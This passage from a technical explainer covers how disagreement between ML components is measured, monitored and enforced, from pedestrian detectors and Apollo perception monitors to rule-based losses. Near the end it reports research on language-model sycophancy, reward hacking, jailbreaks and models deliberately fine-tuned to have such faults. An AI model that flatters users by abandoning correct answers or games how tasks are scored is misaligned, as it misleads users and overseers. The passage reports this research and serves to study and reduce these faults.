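Suppose components A and B each label 1,000 objects "pedestrian" or "not a pedestrian", and 200 of the objects really are pedestrians. A misses 40 pedestrians and raises 40 false alarms, for a total of 80 errors. B misses 60 pedestrians and raises 40 false alarms, for a total of 100 errors. Both are wrong about the same 30 objects, 20 of which are pedestrians.

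| A's label | B's label | Objects | Actual pedestrians | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | 130 | 120 | 10 |
| Pedestrian | Not a pedestrian | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Not a pedestrian | Pedestrian | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Not a pedestrian | Not a pedestrian | 750 | 20 | 730 |

The disagreement rate is the share of objects that get different labels from A and B. Here it is 120 out of 1,000, or 12%. A alone mislabels 50 of these objects, and B alone mislabels the other 70.

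The disagreement rate can never exceed the sum of the two error rates. Whenever A and B give an object different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so each disagreement requires at least one error. A and B make 180 errors in total, so they can't disagree about more than 180 objects. Shared errors lower the number further. With only two possible labels, two wrong components give the same label, so each shared error uses up two errors without producing a disagreement:

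disagreement rate = A's error rate + B's error rate − 2 × joint error rate

For A and B, this is 8% + 10% − 2 × 3% = 12%. With more than two labels, two wrong components can still disagree, for example by labelling a traffic cone "pedestrian" and "cyclist". The disagreement rate can then be higher than the formula gives, but not higher than the sum of the error rates. It also can't be lower than their difference, which is 2% here.

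Engineers who don't have the correct labels can use this limit in reverse, to find a minimum for the combined error rate. If two components disagree 12% of the time, their error rates add up to at least 12%, so at least one of them is wrong at least 6% of the time. The disagreement rate doesn't set a useful upper limit on errors, because two components that label everything "not a pedestrian" never disagree but miss every pedestrian.

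An alarm that goes off whenever A and B disagree catches 120 of the 150 objects with any error, or 80%. Every alarm signals an error by one of the two. The alarm is less useful if the car acts on A's labels and uses B only as a check, because it then catches 50 of A's 80 errors, and 70 of the 120 alarms go off when A is right.

The 30 joint errors do not set off the alarm. If A's and B's errors were independent, A would be wrong about 8% of the 100 objects that B gets wrong, which would give 8 joint errors. Part of the excess comes from pedestrians being harder than other objects for both components to classify. A misses 20% of pedestrians and B misses 30%, while each mistakes only 5% of other objects for pedestrians. If errors were independent within each group, both components would miss the same 12 pedestrians and mistake the same 2 other objects for pedestrians, giving 14 joint errors.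 The other 16 need another explanation, such as poor light or similar training data.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two components can agree often just because one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A labels 200 of the 1,000 objects "pedestrian" and B labels 180. If they assigned these labels at random, they would agree on "pedestrian" for 0.20 × 0.18 = 3.6% of objects and on "not a pedestrian" for 0.80 × 0.82 = 65.6%, so chance agreement is 69.2%. Observed agreement is 88%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.692) ÷ (1 − 0.692), or about 0.61. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

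Kappa depends heavily on how common each class is. Suppose the car moves to a motorway, where only 20 of 1,000 objects are pedestrians, and A and B make each kind of error, alone and jointly, at the same rates as before. Although neither component has changed, the disagreement rate falls from 12% to about 8%, which looks like an improvement. Chance agreement rises to 88%, however, so kappa also falls, to about 0.34, suggesting that agreement has worsened.

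Kappa is also 0 whenever one component gives every case the same label and the other doesn't. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every logic problem, so its answers had a kappa of 0 with the probe's labels, although its scores ranked the conclusions fairly well. A high kappa doesn't mean the labels are right, because shared errors raise it too.

### Comparing probabilities

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the components' probabilities instead of their labels. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 bit for an even choice between two. For probability distributions P and Q with average M:

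H(P) = −Σ p log₂ p

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if each component is certain of a different label. In between, it doesn't follow the hard labels closely:

| Probabilities of "pedestrian" | Labels at a threshold of 0.5 | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.20 | Different | 0.40 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | Same | 0.17 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | Different | 0.0003 |

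The pair in the second row agrees on the label, but its divergence is hundreds of times higher than that of the contradictory pair in the third row. Divergence is useful for finding strong conflicts, since a contradiction between 0.51 and 0.49 may depend on tiny changes in the data. But an engineer who uses it to count contradictions will miss some and include pairs that agree. Overconfidence also distorts divergence, because a component can raise it by giving more extreme probabilities without changing any labels.

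Averages can hide the most serious cases. If ten of the 1,000 objects have a divergence of 1 bit and the rest have none, the average is 0.01. The average is about the same if every object gets 0.56 from one component and 0.44 from the other. Engineers therefore need to look at the largest values as well as the average.

### How often components break a rule

When outputs describe different properties, engineers can count how often the outputs break a constraint. Suppose another head labels the same 1,000 objects "person" or "not a person", and the constraint is that every pedestrian is a person. If this head labels 24 of A's 200 "pedestrian" objects "not a person", the system breaks the constraint for 2.4% of all objects, but for 12% of the 200 objects to which the constraint applies.

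Li and colleagues define both rates and show how much they can differ. They tested BERT, an older language model, on the rule that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. BERT broke this rule for 18.1% of 100,000 sentence pairs, and for 59.6% of the pairs where it predicted a contradiction in at least one direction.

The two rates can also show different amounts of improvement. BERT trained on only 5% of the labelled examples broke the rule for 25.3% of all pairs and 62.4% of those where the rule applied. Using all the examples cut the overall rate by more than a quarter but barely changed the conditional rate. Dividing each overall rate by its conditional rate gives the share of pairs to which the rule applied, which fell from about 41% to 30%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from predicting fewer contradictions.

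The conditional rate is needed because a model could get an overall rate of zero by never predicting a contradiction. But the conditional rate doesn't show how often the problem occurs, and it becomes unreliable if the rule applies to only a few cases. Neither rate catches outputs that are wrong but consistent, such as "pedestrian" and "person" for a lamp post.

Researchers often count a case as inconsistent if it breaks any rule, so the measured rate also depends on the number of rules. If a system broke each of 243 rules in 1% of cases, independently of the others, about 91% of cases would break at least one. Rates based on different sets of rules are therefore hard to compare. For continuous outputs such as depth, researchers can instead average the size of the discrepancies, as in a measure called consistency energy.

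### Detecting contradictions while the system runs

A car's software has to work out which outputs describe the same object before it can compare them. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, describe how they did this for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Their monitor pairs the outputs that are closest in time and discards obstacles outside the area that both sensors can see. It then matches the remaining obstacles so that the distances between matched pairs are as small as possible, and runs three tests:

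- The misdetection test fails if the two outputs contain different numbers of obstacles.
- The misposition test fails if two matched obstacles are at least 2.5 metres apart.
- The misclassification test fails if two matched obstacles have different classes.

Only the last test checks for contradictory labels, and it depends on correctly matching obstacles between channels. Suppose the camera channel misses a pedestrian on the left and the lidar channel misses a cyclist on the right. Each channel reports one obstacle, so the misdetection test passes. The monitor may match the pedestrian to the cyclist and report a position error and a class error, although both channels correctly described what they detected.

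Engineers can also write simpler checks for errors they expect. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) calls these checks model assertions. Each is a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score, which is zero for no alarm and higher for more serious problems. The paper's sensor example counts the lidar boxes that don't overlap any camera box. It doesn't compare labels or count camera boxes without a lidar match.

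The researchers tested a check of this kind on vehicles in nuScenes by projecting the lidar boxes onto the camera images. The check took 28 lines of code. They examined 50 randomly chosen alarms and found a real error in 98% of them. That figure is the check's precision, the share of alarms that are justified, and it doesn't measure how many errors the check missed. The high precision is also less impressive than it looks, because the camera detector scored only 10.6 mAP before retraining and made so many errors that even random alarms would often have coincided with one.

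The main advantage of assertions over alarms based on low confidence is that they can catch errors a model makes with high confidence. In a street video, for example, a car's box may vanish for one frame and then return. Assertions that check for this and similar faults found wrong boxes with higher confidence than 94% of all boxes in the video. Other assertions look for labels that change too quickly. Medical guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, so one assertion raises an alarm if a model switches to another label and back within 30 seconds. These changes can reveal errors when there is no second component to compare, though they aren't contradictions between components.

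### Finding the faulty component

When A and B disagree, A is right about 70 of the 120 objects and B about 50. Always siding with A is therefore right in 58% of these cases, but it reproduces A's labels, including all 80 of A's errors. Doing better requires evidence beyond the two labels.

One option is to add a third component, C, and take a majority vote. If C classifies 90% of the 120 disputed objects correctly, the vote gets 108 of them right and 12 wrong. The 30 joint errors remain because A and B outvote C, so the total is 42 errors, compared with 80 for A alone. But disputed objects are probably harder than average for C too, and if C classified only 58% of them correctly, the vote would be no better than A.

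C can also reveal errors that A and B share, even when they outvote it. If C is right about 27 of the 30 objects that A and B both get wrong, it disagrees with them on those 27. The vote still gives the wrong label, but the disagreement can trigger an alarm.

Antonante and colleagues organise such comparisons into a diagnostic graph, which links each test to the faults that could make it fail. If the camera output conflicts with both the lidar and radar outputs, but those two agree, a single camera fault could explain all three results. Alternatively, the lidar and radar channels could share an error. One of the researchers' methods picks the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests, which amounts to assuming that shared errors are rare.

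The researchers also give conditions under which the tests identify every fault. Different sets of faults must always produce different test results. A system with only two components doesn't meet this condition, because a fault in either one makes the same comparison fail. If every test compares two components and may pass when both are faulty, their theorem requires at least three components to guarantee identifying one fault and at least five to guarantee identifying two.

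The guarantee for Apollo depends heavily on shared errors. The researchers' graph has 18 tests covering 16 possible faults. If every test failed whenever it should, the graph could identify any combination of up to five faults. If a test may pass when all the faults it covers are present, the limit drops to three. If a test may pass whenever any fault is present, there is no guarantee.

Another of their methods estimates how likely each fault is. It uses the probability p_d that a test detects a fault and the probability p_a that it gives a false alarm:

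probability that a test passes = product of (1 − p_d) for each fault present × product of (1 − p_a) for each fault absent

Suppose p_d is 0.9 and p_a is 0.05 for both the camera and the lidar. By the formula, the probability that the test passes is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 if only the camera is faulty, and it falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if both are. But if both detectors miss the same obstacle, they agree with each other, so the test is likely to pass.

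The researchers tested their methods on Apollo in a driving simulator. The best one, which used probabilities learned from past faults, correctly classified 93.3% of possible faults as present or absent. A much simpler method, which attributed faults to whichever source the engineers had ranked as less reliable, reached 92.4%. Of the faults the probabilistic method reported, 85% were real, but it detected only 67% of the faults that were present. It correctly determined whether any fault was present 76.7% of the time, compared with 89.1% for a rule that raised an alarm after any failed test. The probabilistic method sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. Engineers who only need a warning may therefore be better off raising an alarm after any failed test.

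One simulation shows both the value and the limits of comparing sensors. As a deer crossed the road, the radar channel detected it and the camera channel didn't, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, and for a few metres both the lidar and camera channels missed it. The remaining outputs agreed, so the alarm stopped while the deer was still on the road. The researchers suggest a better test could take into account that an obstacle is unlikely to have vanished.

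### Using known weaknesses and earlier frames

Engineers can also choose between two components according to the conditions in which each tends to fail. Suppose A is a camera channel, and 40 of the 50 errors that only A makes happen at night, as do 20 of the 70 that only B makes. Using B's output at night and A's by day resolves 90 of the 120 disagreements correctly, compared with 70 for always using A's. Total errors fall from 80 to 60, including the 30 that both components make, which this rule can't correct. The rule requires labelled examples from both conditions and may fail in conditions that nobody has tested.

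Kang and colleagues used a rule of this kind to create new training boxes for the camera detector from lidar detections. Retraining raised the camera detector's score from 10.6 to 14.1 mAP, so the lidar boxes were right often enough to help, but this doesn't show that the lidar detector was right in any particular case when the two detectors disagreed.

An attack can make a normally reliable sensor unreliable. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five systems that combine cameras and radar against eight kinds of simulated attack on cameras and three on radar. The camera attacks did much more damage, partly because the systems relied heavily on camera features. They point out that disagreement doesn't always show which sensor is corrupted, and that an attacked sensor can produce wrong results with high confidence.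 Picking the more confident sensor could therefore make things worse.

They propose using earlier frames to judge which sensor is at fault. The software would predict the current scene from recent fused frames and the car's own motion, then compare each sensor's data with the prediction. If the camera data differ from it much more than the radar data do, the camera is more likely to be at fault. The researchers haven't tested this. Earlier frames may already contain the corrupted sensor's errors, and the prediction can't include something that has only just appeared. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, data from the sensor that detects the pedestrian will differ more from the prediction than data from the one that doesn't.

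The Apollo tests offer some indirect evidence that earlier frames may be more useful for avoiding false alarms than for finding more faults. Adding comparisons between consecutive frames raised the best method's overall accuracy only from 93.3% to 93.6%, but the highest precision for faults in the sensors' outputs rose from about 90% to 97%.

### Does disagreement predict error?

If two networks have the same error rate, their disagreement rate can be anywhere from zero to twice that error rate. For some networks, it is close to the error rate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design and training images, varying only the random starting weights or the order of the images. They then compared each pair's labels on new images.

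The error rate was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so a pair that disagreed on 10% of the images would have an error rate of about 10% to 13%. When the two networks learned from separate sets of images, the error rate was between 0.9 and 1 times the disagreement rate. Engineers could therefore estimate the error rate of such networks without labelling any new images.

The researchers attribute the match between disagreement and error rates to calibration. Suppose 70% of a large group of trained networks would label a certain kind of image "cat" and 30% would label it "dog". Two networks picked at random disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the group is well calibrated, 70% of these images are cats, so a randomly chosen network is wrong with a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, also 0.42. If only half of the images are cats, the networks still disagree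 42% of the time, but the error rate rises to 50%.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that this explanation is circular in practice. To know that the networks are calibrated on new images, engineers need the correct labels, and with those they could measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the note.

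Kirsch and Gal also tested whether networks stay calibrated when they disagree. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, then tested them on new photographs from that set and on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. Calibration worsened as disagreement increased on both sets, and was worse overall on CINIC-10. The error rate still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement. The reply therefore weakens the explanation more than the finding. Disagreement still indicated well which images were risky, but calibration can't guarantee that the disagreement and error rates will match on new data.

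Their mathematics also shows that disagreement may add less information than it seems to. Averaging the 25 networks' labels gives one set of probabilities. If these are 0.7 and 0.3, the expected disagreement is 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42, which only measures how uncertain the averaged prediction is. According to Kirsch and Gal, a 2022 study by Garg and others found that a method based on prediction uncertainty estimated error better than disagreement did, although it also became less accurate on unfamiliar data.

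The two rates can stop matching when the data changes. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four kinds of image (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on all four. For networks that had already learned from a large set of general images, the two rates were close in most cases. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

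A close match between the disagreement rate and the error rate also implies that the networks share many errors. If two networks are each wrong about 10% of images and disagree about 10%, at least half of each network's errors must be on images the other also gets wrong. If their errors were independent, the share would be only a tenth. A and B disagree about 12% of objects and have an average error rate of 9%, so their disagreement rate overstates their error rate. The two rates would match if A and B shared 45 errors instead of 30. There is no reason to expect the rates to match for a camera and a lidar, because the evidence for the match comes from networks of the same design.

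### Shared errors in independently built systems

Engineers have often tried to avoid shared errors by having separate teams build each component. Software engineers call this N-version programming. Several programmers write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority result. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) traces the idea to 1978 and explains that high costs limited it mostly to safety-critical systems.

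Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases each, according to the engineer Jack Ganssle. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that more than one version failed on the same input far more often than expected. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the program they had tested. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described the work inaccurately.

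Components can share errors without having influenced each other, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 objects are dark or partly hidden, and A misclassifies 50 of them and B misclassifies 60. Of the 900 easier objects, A misclassifies 30 and B misclassifies 40. Even if their errors are independent within each group, A and B would both misclassify about 30 of the hard objects and one or two of the easy ones. That is enough to explain all 30 joint errors in the example. Having separate teams build A and B wouldn't remove these errors, because the objects would be just as hard to see.

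Testing can't easily rule out shared errors in very reliable systems. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, both would fail together once in 100 million runs. Confirming a rate that low would take several hundred million runs. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs, and that expert judgment isn't a strong enough substitute.

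Language models have revived interest in the method by making extra versions easy to write, according to Shape of Code. But if one model writes every version, it may make the same mistake in all of them. Antonante and colleagues raise the same concern about classifiers trained on similar data.

Recent counts from cars and language models show the same excess of joint errors. In the 2026 nuScenes study by Cao and colleagues, both detectors missed 31.2% of the objects, compared with about 21% expected if their misses were independent. Distance explains some of the excess, but even within 10 metres, both detectors missed 5.2% of objects, compared with about 3% expected.

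The excess was larger for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that Villuri and colleagues tested. Its answer and the probe's label were both wrong on 30 of the 1,200 logic problems, compared with about 4 expected if the errors were independent. On those 30, the probe would have confirmed a wrong answer. The overlap isn't surprising, since the answer and the label both come from the same model's activations.

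## Can components be made to agree, and does that make them right?

Engineers can make components agree by changing the training, building a constraint into the network, or correcting the outputs afterwards. Each approach can make contradictions rare or impossible. Accuracy sometimes improves too, but a system can satisfy every constraint and still be wrong. Forcing components to agree can spread one component's error to another, and it removes the disagreement that would have shown that something was wrong.

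### Turning a rule into a loss

Li and colleagues added logical rules to the training of BERT, so that breaking a rule raises the loss just as a wrong label does. One rule, symmetry, is that if sentence P contradicts sentence H, then H contradicts P. The model's labels either satisfy this rule or break it, but training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the network's weights, so the researchers replaced labels with probabilities and logical operations with arithmetic. "If A then B" becomes the smaller of 1 and b ÷ a, where a and b are the probabilities of A and B. This value is 1 when B is at least as probable as A, and it shrinks as b falls below a.

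Let c₁ be the probability that P contradicts H, and c₂ the probability that H contradicts P. The rule applies in both directions, so its value is:

min(1, c₂ ÷ c₁) × min(1, c₁ ÷ c₂)

Taking the negative logarithm, as the standard loss does, gives:

symmetry loss = |ln c₁ − ln c₂|

The loss is 0.69 if the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, and zero if they are equal. The formula doesn't use the correct labels, so the researchers could also apply it to 100,000 unlabelled pairs of sentences. They derived a similar loss for rules about three sentences, such as the one that links P, H and Z, and added both losses to the ordinary loss with adjustable weights.

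The table compares BERT with and without these losses, after training on all the labelled examples. SNLI and MultiNLI are two standard test sets.

| | Without rule losses (%) | With rule losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry rule broken, all pairs | 19.3 | 1.1 |
| Symmetry rule broken, where it applied | 59.7 | 25.5 |
| Three-sentence rules broken, all triples | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Three-sentence rules broken, where they applied | 15.2 | 4.2 |
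| Accuracy on SNLI | 90.3 | 90.2 |
| Accuracy on MultiNLI | 84.0 | 84.2 |

The model became far more consistent but no more accurate. Its accuracy didn't fall, partly because the researchers chose the weights based on accuracy. They report that larger weights significantly reduced accuracy.

The model also satisfied the symmetry rule partly by predicting fewer contradictions. In one run, the share of test pairs for which it predicted a contradiction in at least one direction fell from 27% to 5%. "Neutral" may well be the right label for most of these pairs, since the sentences were image captions drawn at random from the same topic, but nobody had labelled them. Li and colleagues warn that without any labelled examples, the rule losses can push every prediction to "neutral". A model that did this would be useless even though it broke none of the rules.

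### Agreement along different paths

Some constraints are hard to program, such as the one between the depth of each point in a photograph and the direction each surface faces. Zamir and colleagues trained networks to learn such constraints from data.

Suppose network f predicts surface directions from a photograph x, and network g converts surface directions into depth. If y is the correct set of directions, the loss for training f is:

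|f(x) − y| + |g(f(x)) − g(y)|

The left term is the ordinary error, and the right term is the difference between the predicted and correct directions after both are converted into depth. An error that is small in direction, such as a blurred table edge, may be large in depth, so the right term trains f more strongly to correct it. The method can also use longer paths, for example by converting the depth into shading and comparing that.

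The researchers started with a loss that required the converted surface directions to match the depth that another network predicted from the same photograph. They replaced it with the version above partly because the new loss is easier to train. It also tolerates a flawed converter, because both terms are zero when f predicts the directions correctly, however badly g converts them. And it compares f's output only with correct labels, so a mistake by the depth network can't pull a correct prediction away from the truth.

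The table gives errors (lower is better) on two collections of indoor images, Taskonomy and Replica. The baseline networks had the same design but learned each task separately.

| Prediction and how the researchers measured it | Baseline | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Surface direction, converted into depth (Taskonomy) | 8.17 | 4.32 |
| Surface direction, measured directly (Taskonomy) | 5.95 | 6.08 |
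| Depth, measured directly (Taskonomy) | 2.27 | 2.29 |
| Surface direction, measured directly (Replica) | 4.96 | 4.80 |
| Depth, measured directly (Replica) | 1.99 | 1.63 |

The converted error improved most, and it closely resembles what the method trains the network to reduce. The direct errors barely changed on Taskonomy. Zamir and colleagues argue that walls and ceilings, which are easy to predict, dominate the direct average and hide improvements in fine detail. The gains on Replica, which has more detailed measurements, partly support this. But when they trained on only 0.25% of the data, the direct error for surface direction on Taskonomy rose from 8.17 to 9.19, even though the converted error fell.

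The evidence is stronger for unfamiliar images. On scenes from the video game Doom, the error was 54.3 with consistency and 64.5 without it. On outdoor driving scenes, it was 55.8 with consistency and 59.1 without it. The gains seem to come from the learned relationships. When random networks replaced the trained converters, the converted error on Taskonomy was 8.59, no better than the baseline.

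The same paths provide a warning signal. To calculate an image's consistency energy for surface direction, software predicts the directions straight from the photograph and again through each of the other tasks. It then compares each indirect prediction with the direct one:

consistency energy = average over the paths of (difference − usual difference) ÷ standard deviation of the difference

Suppose the path through depth gives a difference of 0.09, where 0.05 is usual, and the path through shading gives 0.06, where 0.04 is usual. If the standard deviation is 0.02 for both, the differences are 2 and 1 standard deviations above usual. The energy is their average, 1.5, which means the paths disagree much more than usual.

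On Taskonomy, energy correlated with the true error at 0.67. It also separated familiar images from those in the Doom and driving collections with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 for a method designed to detect unusual data.

### Building the rule into the network

A loss discourages contradictions but can't rule them out. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, by Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), describes C-HMCNN, a network that can't break rules such as "every dog is an animal". Its last layer sets each class's score to the highest score among that class and its subclasses. If the heads give 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "animal", the layer leaves "dog" at 0.6 and raises "animal" to 0.6, so no single threshold can produce "dog" without "animal".

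The layer creates a problem during training, though. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, so the correct labels are "not a dog" and "animal". The standard loss is −ln(1 − 0.6) for "dog" plus −ln(0.6) for "animal". Both terms depend on the dog head's score, because the layer has copied it to the "animal" output. Lowering that score reduces the dog term but increases the animal term. Their total is smallest at 0.5, so training on this photograph would lower the dog score only that far. The animal head's own score has no effect on the output, so it would stay at 0.4.

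The problem is worse at lower scores. If the heads gave 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "animal", the standard loss would raise the dog score for a photograph of a cat. Extra levels in the hierarchy also make it worse, because every broader class is given the same score. With ten broader classes, such as "mammal" and "vertebrate", the loss would push the dog score toward 10/11, or about 0.91.

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore changed the loss as well. When "animal" is correct, the dog score now counts towards the animal score in the loss only if the photograph shows a dog. For the cat, the total loss becomes −ln(1 − 0.6) − ln(0.4), so training lowers the dog score and raises the animal head's own score.

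C-HMCNN was tested on 20 datasets, most of them about gene functions, and had the best result of five systems on 17. A further test on eight of the datasets measured what each part contributed, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. An ordinary network whose outputs were corrected afterwards averaged 0.225. Training with the layer in place raised this to 0.237, and the new loss raised it to 0.241. Enforcing the rule during training therefore worked better than enforcing it afterwards, but the gain was small.

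*Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) extended the approach to rules with several conditions, such as a rule that a scan showing the abdomen, but neither its middle nor its upper part, must show the lower abdomen. The extended network keeps every label that the underlying network predicts, even a wrong one, and adds whatever the rules require. If a toy sets off the dog head, the output will be both "dog" and "animal".

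### Repairing the verdicts afterwards

Engineers who can't retrain a model can still correct its outputs by treating each verdict as a probability and choosing the most probable combination that satisfies the constraints. BeliefBank (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) and ConCoRD (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) apply this to language models' answers.

Suppose a system gives 0.6 for "dog", 0.7 for "mammal" and 0.4 for "animal". With a threshold of 0.5, its labels are "dog", "mammal" and "not an animal", which is impossible. Four combinations satisfy the rules that every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal:

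| Dog | Mammal | Animal | Product of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.168 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.112 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.048 |
| No | No | No | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.072 |

The best combination changes "not an animal" to "animal". If "mammal" had scored only 0.3, the best combination would be "no" for all three labels, and the repair would withdraw "dog" instead. This makes the repair more flexible than C-HMCNN's layer, which can only raise scores.

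Like the use of Bayes' rule for sensors, this calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the dog and mammal heads both misclassify a dog-shaped toy, they can overturn a correct "not an animal" classification.

The constraints may also be unreliable. ConCoRD gets them from a model that judges whether two answers entail or contradict each other, so people don't have to write rules by hand. Li and colleagues found that BERT often broke the symmetry rule on the same kind of task, so some of the constraints are likely to be wrong. One remedy is to penalize breaking a rule instead of forbidding it. The original, contradictory labels have a product of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.252. If breaking a rule cuts the product by 90%, it drops to 0.025 and the labels are repaired. If the rule is doubtful and the cut is only 20%, the product drops to 0.202, which is still the highest, so the contradiction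 stays.

### Consistency training for language models

Consistency training applies the same idea to different versions of one question. For example, a user may ask for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7. In another version, the user adds that they think the answer is 14. A model that gives up the right answer to agree with the user is called sycophantic.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, by Irpan and colleagues (2025), compares two methods. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) records the model's answer to a plain prompt and trains it to give the same answer to an altered version of that prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to have similar activations for the two prompts. Neither method requires anyone to supply the correct answer. They reduced sycophancy equally well, but BCT did better against jailbreaks, which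 are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried other internal targets. One was attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Another was the activations in the MLP, a different part of each layer. Averaged over five models, training attention to match lowered a measure of biased answers to 0.019, and training MLP activations to match lowered it to 0.19. Both did substantially better than BCT.

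Matching internal states could also make a problem worse. In one test, a user repeatedly rejected a model's answers, which can lead some models to write replies that resemble distress. In the one model tested, BCT nearly eliminated these replies, while all three methods that match internal states made them more common than without training.

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-consistency should become a general training objective. Standard training scores each response separately, but detecting sycophancy requires comparing responses to see whether the answer changes with the user's opinion. The paper recommends combining any consistency objective with one based on correct answers or external rewards, to rule out trivial solutions such as a model that labels everything neutral.

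In a UK AI Security Institute experiment, described in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to have particular faults. They then trained the 108 resulting models with seven consistency methods, which use answers supplied by the model itself. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, in 80% of runs. But sycophancy usually got worse, falling in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. These percentages don't measure how large the changes were.

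Africa and Mani explain part of the difference with a theorem about methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Agreement reached this way amplifies whichever behaviour scores higher. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are sycophantic, meaning they endorse the user's mistake, and the method keeps the most confident of three. If sycophantic answers are always more confident than honest ones, the method keeps a sycophantic answer unless all three are honest, so the sycophancy rate rises to 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If they are always less confident, the method keeps one only when all three are sycophantic, so the rate falls to 0.4³, or 6%.

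However, training on the model's own answers without selecting among them produced much of the reduction in faults such as reward hacking, so some of the benefit came from the extra training rather than from agreement.

These results seem to conflict with the success of BCT, which was one of the seven methods. A likely reason is that Africa and Mani had deliberately trained sycophancy into their models, whereas Gautam and colleagues started from ordinary ones. BCT trains a model to repeat the answer it gives to the plain prompt, so it helps most when that answer is good and adding the user's opinion makes it worse.

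### When does agreement improve accuracy?

Some repairs are guaranteed to help if the constraint is true. The table shows the total squared error for three repairs to the scores of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "animal". This error is the sum of the squared differences between the scores and the correct values, which are 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

| Photograph | No repair | Raise "animal" to 0.6 | Lower "dog" to 0.4 | Set both to 0.5 |
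|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| A cat | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| No animal | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Setting both scores to 0.5 reduces the error whatever the photograph shows. More generally, whenever two scores break a true rule of this kind, moving them the shortest distance needed to satisfy it reduces the total squared error.

The guarantee covers only the total, not each score. If the photograph shows a dog, the dog head's score was already on the right side of the threshold, and the repair moves it away from the correct value. The total improvement may also be tiny, as it is for the dog, and scores of exactly 0.5 don't favour either label. The other repairs have no guarantee. Raising "animal" to 0.6 helps with dogs and cats but spreads the dog head's error to the "animal" score when there is no animal, so engineers need to know which kind of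 mistake is more common.

The guarantee also no longer holds if the constraint is false. Suppose the label "dog" was meant to include toys. The correct labels for a toy dog are then "dog" and "not an animal". The original scores favour these labels, with an error of 0.32, but all three repairs raise the error to at least 0.50.

False constraints are easy to write. Pres and colleagues give an example in which a model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan and should therefore reject the claim that his era was part of Japan's feudal period. As written, their rule requires opposite answers to any two statements that contradict each other. But both statements are false, since other emperors followed Meiji and his era came after the feudal period. A model that correctly rejected both would break the rule. The rule should forbid accepting both statements but allow rejecting both,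 just as a rule for labeling objects should allow for one that is neither a pedestrian nor a truck.

### Can consistency alone identify the truth?

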